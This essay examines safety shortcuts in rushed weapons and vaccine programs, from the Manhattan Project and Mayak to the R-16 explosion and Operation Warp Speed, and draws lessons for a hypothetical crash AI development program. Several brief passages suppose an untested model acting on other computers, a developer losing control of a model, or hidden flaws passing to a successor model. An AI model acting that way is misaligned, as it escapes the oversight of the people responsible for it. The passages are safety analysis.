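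The best-known analysis is LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin. Hackaday dates their findings to about six months before Trinity, the first bomb test, on July 16, 1945. But the historian Alex Wellerstein points out on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that LA-602 is dated August 14, 1946. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, which Wellerstein knows only from references to it. The physicists therefore studied the question before the test, though perhaps not with exactly the reasoning in LA-602.

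LA-602 compares two rates. In very hot air, nitrogen nuclei collide, react and release energy. The hot electrons around them give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The report calls the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost as radiation / energy released by reactions

If the factor is above 1, burning air loses heat faster than it produces it, and the fire goes out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists assumed about the highest rate they considered possible. Even then, the factor's lowest value was about 1.6, at roughly 120 billion degrees.

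The margin was only 1.6, but no bomb of the time could have heated enough air to that temperature. The reaction would have needed a fireball at least 57 meters in radius. By the report's figures, heating it would have taken the complete fission of about 1,500 metric tons of uranium or plutonium, with all the energy going into the air. The Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In a larger fireball, the electrons would also lose energy to radiation faster, which would widen the margin.

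LA-602 still concluded that further work was highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental data. Teller had written to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity, when the conclusions required extrapolating further from known facts. Wellerstein suspects that Teller exaggerated the earlier doubt to make a hydrogen bomb sound safe by comparison. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory found that even the oceans would burn only if they contained 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and someone set off a 20-million-megaton bomb.

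The project's physicists studied this possible danger early and went ahead because they had good reason to think it wasn't real, so this was not a shortcut. The weakness was in who checked the answer. In 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics outside the project, worried that an underwater test might ignite the sea. He wrote to Bethe that the case for taking even a slight risk of such a disaster looked very weak to an outsider. His letter reached Groves, but Wellerstein can't tell whether it changed anything.

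The physicists tested a plutonium bomb at Trinity because they doubted that its design would work. It used explosives to squeeze the plutonium evenly from all sides. They did not test the uranium bomb before the attack on Hiroshima. Its design was much simpler, so they were far more confident that it would work, and a test would have caused a delay by using up uranium that had taken many months to produce.

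### Uranium storage at Oak Ridge

Enriched uranium can start a chain reaction if too much of it is in one place, and water makes this easier by slowing the neutrons that split the atoms. Less than a kilogram of uranium-235 is enough in a water solution, compared with roughly 50 kilograms as a bare metal sphere. The reaction would release a burst of radiation that could kill anyone nearby, though it would not cause an explosion like Hiroshima's. Los Alamos physicists understood this, but most of the staff at the enrichment plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not, because security rules kept them from learning what the uranium was for.

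After the Los Alamos physicist Emilio Segrè reported problems at Oak Ridge, the Los Alamos director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, sent the 26-year-old Richard Feynman there in 1944, according to Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster*. Feynman found workers moving large glass containers of uranium solution around the plant. He also saw a danger that Segrè had missed. In Feynman's account, quoted in Going Postal's *Richard Phillips Feynman*, Segrè had noticed boxes piled up in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. Neutrons pass through an ordinary wall, so the two piles could act as a single pile.

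Officers wanted Feynman to give the workers safety rules without explaining them. *Process Wednesday* (Chemjobber, 2013) quotes his reply that people couldn't obey rules they didn't understand. He added that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff knew how the process worked. Oppenheimer had suggested that argument, and it succeeded. Feynman explained the physics, and the plant's engineers changed how they stored and handled the uranium.

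This danger arose because the Army withheld the information to protect a secret, not because it was in a hurry. An explanation would have taken an afternoon, while a chain reaction could have closed the plant for weeks. A crash AI program could make the same mistake if it kept the results of its most worrying tests from the engineers running the data centers.

### Enriched uranium in a hurry

The clearest shortcuts at Oak Ridge happened at S-50, a plant that slightly enriched uranium before other plants enriched it further. Groves approved it in June 1944. His advisers expected construction to take six months, but he gave the contractor four and wanted production to begin in 75 days. According to *Little known heroes of the nuclear age, part 2* (2014), an account from the Energy Department's Y-12 site at Oak Ridge, the contractor said that 90 days was impossible, and Groves supposedly replied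 that he had 80.

The first unit at S-50 started on September 16, when about a third of the plant was complete. Steam escaped from the pipes with a loud noise. Operators would normally have shut the unit down, but the manager kept it running because he was under pressure to begin production. This meets the definition of a safety shortcut because he knew of the precaution, could have taken it, and skipped it to save time. Nobody died at S-50, but haste gave it a higher accident rate than the project's other production plants. Estimates of how much sooner the plant made the uranium bomb available range from one to three weeks.

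Two weeks before the S-50 plant started, men training for it suffered one of the project's worst accidents. S-50 was a copy of a Navy pilot plant in Philadelphia, where ten soldiers, all volunteers, had gone to learn the process. According to Y-12's *Little known heroes of the nuclear age* (2013), officers told them little except that the work was dangerous and would help win the war.

On September 2, 1944, a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride exploded and broke nearby steam pipes. The gas and steam formed hydrofluoric acid, which severely burned three men. A soldier, John Hoffman, ran into the cloud and pulled them out. The chemists Peter Bragg and Douglas Meigs died, but Private Arnold Kramish survived. Y-12's account lists five casualties, while other accounts report two dead and eleven injured.

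Investigators blamed the cylinders, which were steel with nickel linings. Seamless nickel cylinders would have been safer, but the Army had taken the available nickel for other work. Time pressure may have discouraged the Navy from waiting for the safer cylinders, but the investigators found a shortage, which the Navy could also have faced in a slower wartime program. The case is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than the start of S-50.

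After the accident, Groves stopped the training in Philadelphia and moved the instructors to Oak Ridge. The project took less care with people outside it. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Dragon Bites Twice*, the battleship *Wisconsin* lay within 200 yards of the explosion, and nobody told its crew or the firemen who responded that they had been exposed to uranium hexafluoride.

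### The plutonium reactors at Hanford

The chemical company DuPont built the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, that made plutonium for the bomb. The historian Richard Rhodes describes the first start-up in his *B Reactor 60th Anniversary keynote address*. The B Reactor first sustained a chain reaction late on September 26, 1944. The next morning its operators raised the power to 9 megawatts, and the reaction unexpectedly began to fade. They suspected a water leak and shut the reactor down to look for it.

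The cause was xenon, a gas that forms as uranium splits and absorbs the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Physicists had not predicted the effect at this scale. The reactor could overcome it only because DuPont's engineers had insisted on about 500 more fuel channels than the 1,500 in the original design. Some physicists had resented the extra cost and delay. Without the spare channels, the project would have lost months.

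The project was less careful about radioactive releases. Fuel leaving a reactor contains iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid and can cause cancer. Half of it decays every eight days, so operators can remove most of the danger by waiting before they dissolve the fuel to extract plutonium. In 1945 Hanford shortened the wait because Los Alamos urgently needed plutonium for its bombs, and large amounts of iodine went up the chimneys and drifted over farms and towns.

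The share of iodine left after t days is 2^(−t/8), so about 7.4 percent remains after 30 days and 0.6 percent after 60. Cutting the wait from 60 days to 30 would therefore leave about thirteen times as much iodine in the fuel.

Hanford's early releases are the clearest case of the project taking a shortcut that affected outsiders. Its health staff knew that cooling the fuel reduced the danger, but managers shortened the cooling period to save time, and the plant lengthened it once wartime pressure eased. People living nearby didn't learn how much the plant had released until the government published records in 1986. Some of the harm also came from ignorance, because scientists did not yet realize how much iodine reached children through milk.

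### The neighbors of the Trinity test

Until a few months before Trinity, the test's planners thought much more about the blast than fallout, the radioactive dust that settles downwind. In the spring of 1945, two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned that the dust could endanger people well outside the test site. The project's doctors took the warning seriously. Groves at first resented the warning because an evacuation plan could attract publicity, but he let the doctors prepare.

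The Army stationed about 160 soldiers with trucks near the site to evacuate ranches and small towns if radiation rose too high. Monitoring teams drove the roads with instruments. Groves warned the governor of New Mexico that he might need to declare martial law, but no one warned the residents. The plan depended on measuring fallout after it began to arrive, so it could limit their exposure but not prevent it.

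The schedule also left less choice of weather for the test. American leaders wanted a result in time for President Truman's meeting with Stalin at Potsdam, so Groves kept the date even though the project's meteorologist preferred others. But when thunderstorms arrived that night, Groves and Oppenheimer waited about an hour and a half for them to pass, partly because rain could have brought concentrated fallout down on nearby towns.

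Fallout reached inhabited land to the northeast. Monitors measured high radiation about 20 miles away and later discovered a family the planners had missed, living near one of the worst spots. The Army evacuated nobody and told the press that an ammunition dump had exploded. Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, advised Groves afterward that any similar test should take place at least 150 miles from where people lived.

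Time pressure helps explain the test date and perhaps the incomplete map of residents, which suggests a shortcut in planning. It doesn't explain why the Army warned no one, since a few soldiers could have driven to the ranches the day before and asked people to leave on some pretext, without delaying the test. But the Army feared that even a false explanation would make people curious.

### Clearances, compartments and spies

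Groves considered secrecy essential and spent heavily on it. He protected it mainly by dividing the work into compartments, so that workers knew only what their own jobs required. But the project hired so quickly that some people began work before investigators had finished checking them. Los Alamos also relaxed the compartments for its scientists, because Oppenheimer wanted physicists to discuss problems across the laboratory. A difficulty with the explosives could affect the plutonium, and vice versa. These discussions sped up the work but also gave any spy among the scientists a broad view of it.

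At least two scientists at Los Alamos passed important information to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee and secret communist, arrived with the British team in 1944. *The atomic bomb* (2026) notes that Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists, thought highly of him. Theodore Hall, a physicist from Harvard, joined the laboratory at 18. Each acted without knowing about the other.

Haste contributed to both cases, but not decisively. The Americans saved time by accepting British assurances about Fuchs without fully investigating him themselves. But British security officers had known for years of reports about his communist past and judged the risk acceptable. They cleared him again after the war, when there was no comparable rush, and he kept his access to British nuclear secrets until he confessed in 1950. A slower American program might have accepted him too. Hall was so young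 that a longer check might have found nothing.

The leaks sped up the Soviet project. They confirmed that the Americans were putting enormous resources into a bomb, and later that it worked. They also helped Soviet scientists avoid dead ends. Los Alamos had discovered that a simple gun design, which fires one piece of material into another, would fail with reactor-made plutonium because the reaction would start too early. Fuchs and Hall both reported on the alternative, a ball of plutonium compressed by explosives. Since Soviet officials feared deception, two independent reports were much more convincing than one. Fuchs also supplied detailed dimensions, and the first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, closely copied the American design.

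Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. It couldn't save much more, because the country still had to find uranium, build reactors and make its own plutonium. *The atomic bomb* dates the rapid expansion of the Soviet project to an order from Stalin after the Potsdam conference in 1945. Stolen designs were most useful after that order created an organization that could use them.

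A similar leak could help an AI developer more. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to produce the plutonium, but a rival that copies a model's weights has the finished product and can run it at once if it has enough chips. A crash program that restarted with weak security could therefore lose much of the lead that would let it pause for tests.

### Injury rates and health staff

The Manhattan Project's official record on ordinary accidents is good, which is evidence against the idea that haste generally makes people careless. The Manhattan District (1947), the Army body that ran most of the project, put the project's injury rate 62 percent below that of comparable private industry over 548 million hours of work between January 1943 and June 1945. The figure comes from its history of the safety program, which was completed in 1945 and later supplemented. The rates below count disabling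 injuries per million hours worked.

| Group | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan District, construction | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| Private construction, Labor Department figures | 26.1 | 27.7 |
| Manhattan District, plants and laboratories | 11.8 | 8.1 |
| Chemical companies in the National Safety Council | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| Army ordnance plants | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| All manufacturing, Labor Department figures | 20.0 | 18.4 |

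The advantage over private industry was largest in construction. In 1944 the project's builders suffered injuries at less than a quarter of the private rate, and deaths at about a third of it. The plants and laboratories did worse than private chemical companies in 1943 and only about 20 percent better in 1944. They had more injuries than Army ordnance plants in both years. Running new and poorly understood processes, as the plants and laboratories did, is the work most like an AI developer's, and there the project's advantage was much smaller than 62 percent.

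The District also chose its own comparisons and left out Los Alamos, which had about 5 percent of the project's workers. Its totals cover disabling accidents, which are easy to count, but not cancers that appear decades later. Even so, most of the recorded deaths had ordinary causes. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Deaths during the Manhattan Project*, 62 workers died at Hanford and Oak Ridge from 1943 to 1945, and 54 of them worked in construction. Los Alamos had 24 accidental deaths by September 1946, several of them from construction, driving or horse riding. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog reports that a stuck accelerator caused a truck crash that killed two laborers, and that investigators recommended a larger motor pool so that mechanics could inspect vehicles more often.

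Safety staff had real resources. The Manhattan District employed 72 government safety specialists at their peak, besides those who worked for contractors. Contractors with at least a thousand workers had to hire a full-time safety engineer. The safety program cost an estimated $2.8 million, about a dollar per worker per month. At one enrichment plant, engineers built five guards into high-voltage tanks, including one that cut the current when a worker opened the door.

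Urgency still created hazards. Construction sometimes moved so fast that crews worked on four levels of a building at once, so the safety staff closed holes in the floors, enforced the use of hard hats and avoided dangerous work above other people. The University of Chicago housed some important operations in a building that had been a brewery and then a stable. According to the District's history, university researchers were harder to protect because they were absorbed in urgent technical problems and unused to industrial safety.

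Secrecy also led the Army to refuse entry to most state labor inspectors and insurance companies, so the Manhattan District made its own inspections more thorough. A government restarting AI development could likewise strengthen its own inspections when treaty inspectors left, but its inspectors would work for the organization that set the deadline.

Robert Stone's Health Division at the University of Chicago studied the effects of radiation and worked to protect laboratory staff. In 1943 Groves created a separate Medical Section under Warren, who had worked with industry. Relations between the division and the section soon grew strained, and the Atomic Heritage Foundation argues that the arrangement made the section's staff subservient to Groves. Warren could still deliver an unwelcome conclusion, but the one he gave about Trinity came after the test.

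The District explained its good safety record by saying that safety helped it finish sooner. In one case, a crew was vacuuming dust from high beams without lifelines. After the contractor supplied belts and lines, the men worked so much faster that half as many could do the job. Injuries also meant finding replacements during a wartime labor shortage. These precautions survived partly because they helped the District meet its deadline.

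### Two deaths after the rush

The project's two fatal radiation accidents happened after the wartime pressure had eased. Of the 184 people who died in accidents in the American atomic energy program between 1943 and 1955, only two died from radiation. Both were Los Alamos physicists experimenting by hand with the same ball of plutonium.

On August 21, 1945, eleven days after Japan offered to surrender, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night, stacking metal bricks around a ball of plutonium to see how close it came to a chain reaction. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the plutonium. He dropped one on top, which started a chain reaction, and he died less than four weeks later.

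On May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment. He had placed the ball between two metal shells and was holding them slightly apart with a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped, the shells closed, and he died nine days later. Slotin could have used spacers instead, and colleagues had warned him about his method.

Both men omitted a known precaution, but neither had a wartime deadline. Slotin's laboratory was preparing for nuclear tests that summer, yet nothing required him to use a screwdriver during a demonstration. Habit and overconfidence explain the accidents better than deadline pressure does. Haste may have contributed indirectly, since physicists had developed these methods during the war, when building remote controls would have taken time, and kept using them afterward. Los Alamos stopped doing such experiments by hand only after the second death.

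If this interpretation is right, a crash program can create dangerous habits that outlast it. Such habits might also survive a restraint agreement signed after a first AI race, unless developers used the pause to replace them.

### Which precautions survived

In most of its choices, the Manhattan Project gave more attention to dangers that could stop the work or kill its workforce than to dangers to outsiders and later generations.

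| Case | Who or what was at risk | What happened to the precaution | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the atmosphere | Everyone, including the project | Physicists studied it early | Fear of catastrophe |
| Extra fuel channels at Hanford | The schedule | DuPont kept them despite objections | Doubt about an untried design |
| Construction safety | Workers and the schedule | The District kept and improved it | Injuries slowed the work |
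| Uranium storage at Oak Ridge | Workers and the plant | Missing until Feynman's visit | Secrecy |
| Steam leak at S-50 | Workers and the plant | The manager skipped a shutdown | Time pressure |
| Fuel cooling at Hanford | People downwind | Managers shortened it | Time pressure |
| Warnings before Trinity | People downwind | The Army gave none | Secrecy |
| Experiments by Daghlian and Slotin | The experimenters | They omitted known safeguards | Habit and overconfidence |

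The project's choice of precautions seems to have depended partly on who would suffer if one failed. The time each precaution took could explain why the project kept the atmosphere study, which occupied a few theorists, and shortened the cooling, which saved weeks. But it doesn't explain the Trinity test or the extra fuel channels, which took time and money to build. It also doesn't explain why the Army failed to warn ranchers, when a warning would have taken almost no time or money.

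The steam leak at S-50 is the main exception. A burst pipe could have wrecked the plant Groves was eager to start, yet the manager took the risk. Perhaps he thought serious damage was unlikely, or perhaps his deadline mattered more to him than the project's interests. The physicists' deaths are another exception, because the people at risk chose the method themselves. Their self-interest didn't protect them, probably because they didn't take the danger seriously.

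Espionage fits the pattern only in part. The Soviet bomb was a danger for later years, but Groves put great effort into security during the war. He failed to stop the spying because a few trusted people had already been let in, and because the scientists worked better when they could talk to each other.

If it followed this pattern, a crash program in AI would probably keep tests of whether its model worked, backups against a failed training run and guards at the data center. Tests for harm to the public would be easier to cut, especially if secrecy kept the public from asking about them. It is harder to predict whether the program would keep tests for loss of control. Losing control of a model would threaten the developers as well as everyone else, as a burning atmosphere would have. But the physicists of 1942 could settle most of that question by calculation before they built anything,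 whereas AI developers would have to stop and test a working model while a rival kept going. They might decide, as the manager at S-50 did, that the warning signs could wait.

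## Accidents in later rushed weapons programs

After 1945 the Soviet Union and Britain hurried to build their own nuclear weapons, and the United States set new deadlines for the hydrogen bomb. Some of the accidents that followed did far more damage than any in the Manhattan Project. All of these programs had deadlines, but the link between the deadline and the harm is much stronger in some cases than others.

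### Plutonium and waste at Mayak

Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Stalin's atomic project, directed the construction of the Mayak plutonium complex in great haste and secrecy in the southern Urals between 1945 and 1948. Its first reactor started in June 1948, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*, and had produced weapons-grade plutonium by August 1949, the month of the first Soviet nuclear test.

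*Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010* reports that until 1953, Mayak's workers received an average of about 200 milligray or more a year from radiation sources outside the body. That is about ten times what most countries now allow radiation workers to receive a year on average. Some workers accumulated up to 10 gray over their careers, a dose that would kill almost anyone who received it all at once. In recent decades the average has been no more than 5 milligray a year.

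*Eurados review of retrospective dosimetry techniques for internal exposures to ionising radiation* attributes the high doses at Mayak to flawed processes and protective equipment, and to poor knowledge of how radiation affects the body. Doses that resulted from ignorance weren't caused by shortcuts, but the Soviet authorities adopted radiation safety rules in 1948, so they knew there was some danger. Hanford's workers received far smaller doses, according to *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*, even though DuPont had built Hanford in a wartime rush. Urgency alone therefore can't explain the high doses at Mayak.

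The clearest shortcut came in early 1949, when operators had to remove the uranium fuel from the first reactor to replace corroded, leaking tubes. The normal method was to drop the fuel into a basin of water, but that might have damaged it, and the country had no second load. Waiting for more uranium would have delayed the bomb by many months. Managers instead had workers lift tens of thousands of fuel slugs out of the reactor for reuse, and much of the staff received very high doses of radiation.

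Bad conditions continued after that first deadline. Workers inhaled the most plutonium between 1949 and 1958, when they had no personal respirators. For most of that time the Soviet Union already had a bomb, though it was still trying to catch up with the American stockpile. Habit and indifference may explain these conditions as much as haste does.

Between 1949 and 1956, the plant also poured about 76 million cubic meters of liquid waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers drank from. Most of the radioactivity entered the river in 1950 and 1951. Hanford kept its most dangerous waste in underground tanks, so the safer method was known, but Mayak would have needed time and steel to build enough of them. About 28,000 people lived along the river, and the government eventually moved about 7,500 of them. From 1951 the plant sent much of the waste to a small lake instead.

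On September 29, 1957, one of Mayak's waste tanks exploded after its cooling failed, the liquid boiled away, and the remaining dry salts overheated. The government evacuated between 10,000 and 12,000 people, many of them only after a year or more. Estimates of the deaths vary so widely that no figure is reliable. Soviet investigators blamed the cooling system and poor monitoring. Hurried construction may have contributed to both problems, but the explosion came eight years after the first Soviet bomb, so it is weak evidence about crash programs.

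### The Windscale fire

Britain built two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England, to make plutonium for its first atomic bombs. In July 1954 the cabinet approved a hydrogen bomb. Britain then tightened the schedule to prove the bomb before a test ban could stop it, as the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing limits on testing that might take effect in 1958. An arms control agreement can therefore cause a rush before it is signed, as well as after it collapses.

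The bomb's designers needed tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and had no time to build a new reactor for it. Windscale's managers loaded one of the existing reactors with enriched uranium and with cartridges of lithium and magnesium, which burn easily. They also cut back the metal fins that cooled the fuel, so the reactor ran hotter and produced more. Technical staff warned of the danger, but their superiors dismissed the warnings.

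Another weakness of the reactor was the graphite surrounding its fuel. Neutrons knock atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy that can escape in a sudden burst of heat. Operators released this energy from time to time by heating the graphite, and they began one of these releases on October 7, 1957. The temperature sensors were placed for normal running and missed the hottest parts of the core during a release. The readings seemed to show the core cooling too early, so the operators heated it again the next day. By October 10 the fuel was on fire, and the operators put the fire out with water a day later.

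The fire killed nobody at the time. The authorities destroyed milk from about 500 square kilometers for around a month. Calculations based on the radiation released suggest it caused about 190 cancers, roughly 100 of them fatal, although later studies of the population found no measurable increase.

Filters at the top of the chimneys prevented worse contamination. During construction, the physicist Terence Price had warned that burning fuel could send radioactive dust up the chimneys. Others at a meeting dismissed the idea, but John Cockcroft, who led the project team, ordered the filters anyway. Colleagues who resented the cost and delay called them "Cockcroft's Folly". The filters trapped an estimated 95 percent of the dust. Like the extra fuel channels at Hanford, they were included despite a tight schedule because someone with authority insisted on them.

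William Penney, the head of Britain's bomb laboratory, led the inquiry and concluded that the operators had applied the second heating too soon and too fast, with inadequate instruments. The government's published account also cited organizational weaknesses but did not blame the hydrogen bomb schedule. Managers took a shortcut by using the new fuel loads despite the warnings, accepting a known danger to save time. But the investigators could not tell whether an ordinary uranium cartridge or one of the lithium cartridges had caught fire first, so nobody knows whether the shortcut caused the fire.

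### The R-16 explosion

The evidence is much stronger for the R-16, a Soviet intercontinental missile that exploded on its launch pad in October 1960. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*, which draws on the Soviet rocket designer Boris Chertok, reports that the missile's engineers were ahead of a schedule that set the first launch for July 1961. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, then decided to launch by November 7, 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

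Safety rules at the Baikonur test range required nonessential people to leave before crews fueled the missile, because its propellants were poisonous and ignited on contact with each other. About 150 people, including Nedelin, stayed for the fueling on October 23, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*. The head of the range, General Konstantin Gerchik, could not enforce the rules against Nedelin, his superior.

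A fault in a control panel then burst the wrong seals in the fuel lines, after which the missile could stay fueled for no more than two days. Gerchik later said his team had proposed draining it and taking it off the pad, but their superiors refused. The crew had no procedure for draining it, and the corrosive propellants would have ruined it for another attempt. The crew kept repairing and testing the fully fueled missile while preparing to launch it.

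On the evening of October 24, about 250 people were near the missile, and Nedelin had been sitting within 20 meters of it. The crew had already switched on the onboard batteries when someone reset a control device that an earlier test had left in the wrong position. The reset started the second-stage engine, and its flame burned through the fuel tank below.

Sources disagree about the number of deaths. RussianSpaceWeb counts 92, made up of 74 people on an official list of those killed at the pad, 16 who died later and two soldiers whose bodies searchers found afterward. In 1994 a state commission put the number at 78, and the Russian space agency has since cited an estimate of 126, with a possible range of 60 to 150.

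The investigators of the R-16 missile fire blamed a flaw in the control system and overconfident managers. They said the crew could have prevented the fire by resetting the device before switching on the batteries. They did not blame the deadline in their main conclusions, and even recommended resuming tests in November. But *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster* (Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2015) found that cultural and political influences on safety management were primary causes.

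The silence about the deadline is weak evidence that it didn't matter, because in both countries the people judging its effects were close to it. Leonid Brezhnev led the Soviet investigation on Nikita Khrushchev's orders, and witnesses say that Nedelin took at least two calls that day from the Kremlin asking when the missile would fly. Penney, who led the British inquiry, ran the laboratory that was waiting for Windscale's tritium.

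The Soviet program did change some practices. RussianSpaceWeb reports that engineers improved the flight-control system and that Nedelin's successor as head of the test commission made individuals strictly responsible for technical work. The next R-16 flew on February 2, 1961, about five months ahead of the original schedule. The rush killed dozens of people, including some of the program's leading engineers, but it still saved time, so a government that cared only about the date might have made the same choice again.

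### Hydrogen bombs without safety devices

Some shortcuts cause no accident. In 1952 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for hydrogen bombs that aircraft could deliver by 1954, and military planners feared that the Soviet Union might field one first. The Information Research Division's *History of the Early Thermonuclear Weapons* (1967), an official account from the Sandia weapons laboratory, says that this fear alone justified considerable technical risk. Sandia and the Los Alamos laboratory proposed a bomb, the TX-14, with what they called an "emergency capability".

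The laboratories would not test whether the bomb was suitable for military operations, would have no data on its reliability and would need trained scientists to assemble it. They would also leave out a mechanism for inserting nuclear material during flight, which keeps a capsule of the material outside the bomb until the aircraft is safely in the air. With the capsule outside, a crash on takeoff may set off the bomb's ordinary explosives but can't cause a nuclear explosion.

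The TX-14 bomb entered the American stockpile in February 1954, before anyone had tested its design at full scale. When the United States tested it that April, it released 6.9 megatons, against a forecast of 3 to 4. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of its energy, so a bomber would have needed to be about 25 percent farther away than its crew expected. The Air Force retired the TX-14 in October 1954.

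A second design, the TX-17/24, entered the stockpile in May 1954. Drop tests of the TX-17's parachute began only in November, although bombers needed a parachute to slow the bomb and give them time to escape. Sandia added the insertion mechanism to new bombs in March 1955 and had converted all the older ones by September.

This case passes all three tests for a safety shortcut. The engineers knew about the mechanism and had a type they could adapt, but they postponed it, and the history gives urgency as the reason. The history records no accident with these bombs. In May 1957, however, a bomber accidentally dropped a later version, the Mark 17, near Albuquerque, New Mexico. The explosives went off and dug a crater, but there was no nuclear explosion because the capsule was not in the bomb. A similar accident in 1954 with the capsule in place could have been far worse.

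Secrecy helped keep up the pressure. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953 that was probably not a deliverable hydrogen bomb. The US Atomic Energy Commission could not say so without revealing what it knew, and most Americans still believed the race was close. After an AI restraint agreement collapsed, a government might also keep reassuring intelligence secret, and its developers might rush because they didn't know their rival was well behind.

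### Castle Bravo's physics error

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in a shot called Castle Bravo. The designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15. They had used solid fuel containing two forms of lithium, and they assumed that the more common one, lithium-7, would contribute very little. But when a fast neutron hits lithium-7, it can cause this reaction:

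neutron + lithium-7 → helium-4 + tritium + neutron

The tritium then fuses with other hydrogen in the bomb and releases much more energy. The original neutron loses some energy but can still cause further reactions.

Fallout reached inhabited atolls, and American ships did not evacuate the residents until two to three days later. The fallout also covered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of its 23 crew members died that September.

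The excess yield resulted from a mistake about the physics rather than a safety shortcut, since the designers had not skipped a precaution they knew they needed. With more time, someone might have measured the reaction, but nobody had a particular reason to. An AI developer would be in the same position if a new model had a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for. A longer test schedule helps with such errors only if the testers spend some of it looking for problems they don't expect.

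The handling of the fallout is harder to excuse. Forecasters reported before the test that the winds were becoming less favorable, but the commanders went ahead. They also left people on Rongelap Atoll, which the Navy had evacuated for tests in 1946. Waiting for better winds or evacuating the atoll would have reduced the harm even with the error in the yield. The schedule may have influenced these choices, but confidence in the forecast probably mattered too.

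### A crash program that kept its tests

Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine program, shows that a government can save time without dropping the main safety test. It began in May 2020 and aimed to have hundreds of millions of doses by January 2021. A vaccine normally takes years, partly because companies wait for the results of each trial before paying for the next one and build factories only when they expect approval.

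Warp Speed removed much of that waiting. Companies prepared large trials while earlier ones were still running, and the government paid for factories and doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. It backed six main candidates. If a vaccine failed, taxpayers would lose the money, but no patient would receive the failed vaccine.

The Moderna and Pfizer vaccines entered their final trials in July 2020, with about 30,000 and 44,000 volunteers respectively. Pfizer paid for its own development but had an advance order from the government. The trials compared vaccinated people with others who received a placebo, as they would have in a slower program. Regulators authorized both vaccines that December.

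Several precautions stayed in place despite strong pressure. The Food and Drug Administration asked for about two months of safety data after the final dose for at least half of the volunteers. The White House objected because the request made authorization before the November election practically impossible, but the agency kept it. AstraZeneca's American trial stopped for more than six weeks after one volunteer in Britain became ill. American regulators also did not follow Russia, which had approved a vaccine in August 2020 after trials on only 76 people.

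Haste still caused problems in manufacturing. In early 2021, workers at a Baltimore factory contaminated one vaccine with material from another, ruining up to 15 million doses. Quality checks found the problem before anyone received those doses. The case supports the financial approach, since the program lost vaccine it had paid for but did not harm patients.

The trials also could not detect very rare side effects. If none of n volunteers has a particular side effect, its true rate is probably below about 3/n, which is 1 in 5,000 for 15,000 vaccinated volunteers. The Johnson & Johnson vaccine caused dangerous blood clots in a few people per million, too few for any trial of practical size to find, even without a deadline. Doctors discovered the clots only after millions had received the vaccine.

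### Which AI safety steps can overlap

An AI developer could copy part of this approach by paying for work it might have to throw away. It could train two designs at once and discard the one that failed its safety tests, or build the data centers for serving customers before it knew whether a model was fit to release. It could also hire several teams to examine the same model for different dangers. These measures require more money and computing power, but they don't require cutting back the tests.

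| Safety step | When developers can do it | What limits the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests for dangerous abilities | During training | Some abilities may surprise the testers |
| Protecting the weights and sealing the network | Before a dangerous model exists | Nobody can recall a stolen copy |
| Testing partly trained versions | During training | Later training can change the results |
| Testing the finished model | After training, with several teams at once | The model has to exist first |
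| Correcting a flaw and testing again | After testers find the flaw | The correction may fail or cause new flaws |
| Using a model to build or check its successor | After the first model passes its tests | Hidden flaws could pass to the successor |

Preparing tests in parallel could save a lot of time. A restart standard with four ten-week rounds of tests would take 40 weeks, too long to beat a rival that could finish its takeoff in 28. If each round takes six weeks to prepare and four to run, and separate teams prepare all the tests at once, the total falls to 6 + 4 × 4 = 22 weeks, plus any training time that can't overlap with the tests. The developer would then have a chance of finishing first without shortening any test.

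Less time would be saved if what testers learned from one model changed the tests for the next, and none would be saved if a model failed, because the developer would have to correct it and test it again. The R-16 crew also ran steps in parallel, combining repairs, tests and launch preparations. Two of these steps were safe only in a particular order, but someone reset the device after the batteries were on. A crash AI program could make a similar mistake by letting engineers use a new model on sensitive systems while other staff were still testing whether it obeyed instructions.

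AI also differs from vaccines because an untested model can do harm before its release. It can act on other computers during training or testing, and a thief can copy it, whereas an untested vaccine in a warehouse harms nobody. To take only financial risks, as Operation Warp Speed did, a developer would first have to contain and secure the untested model well enough to make it as harmless as the stored vaccine. This is a reason to put security first in a restart, even though security work can proceed alongside almost everything else.

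### The selection problem

Most of these cases are famous because something went wrong, so by themselves they can't show whether rushing makes disasters more likely. Suppose that four of 20 rushed programs and four of 20 unhurried ones had disasters. A book about only the four rushed programs would make haste look dangerous, even though the rate was the same in both groups. The book would be identical if none of the unhurried programs had had a disaster.

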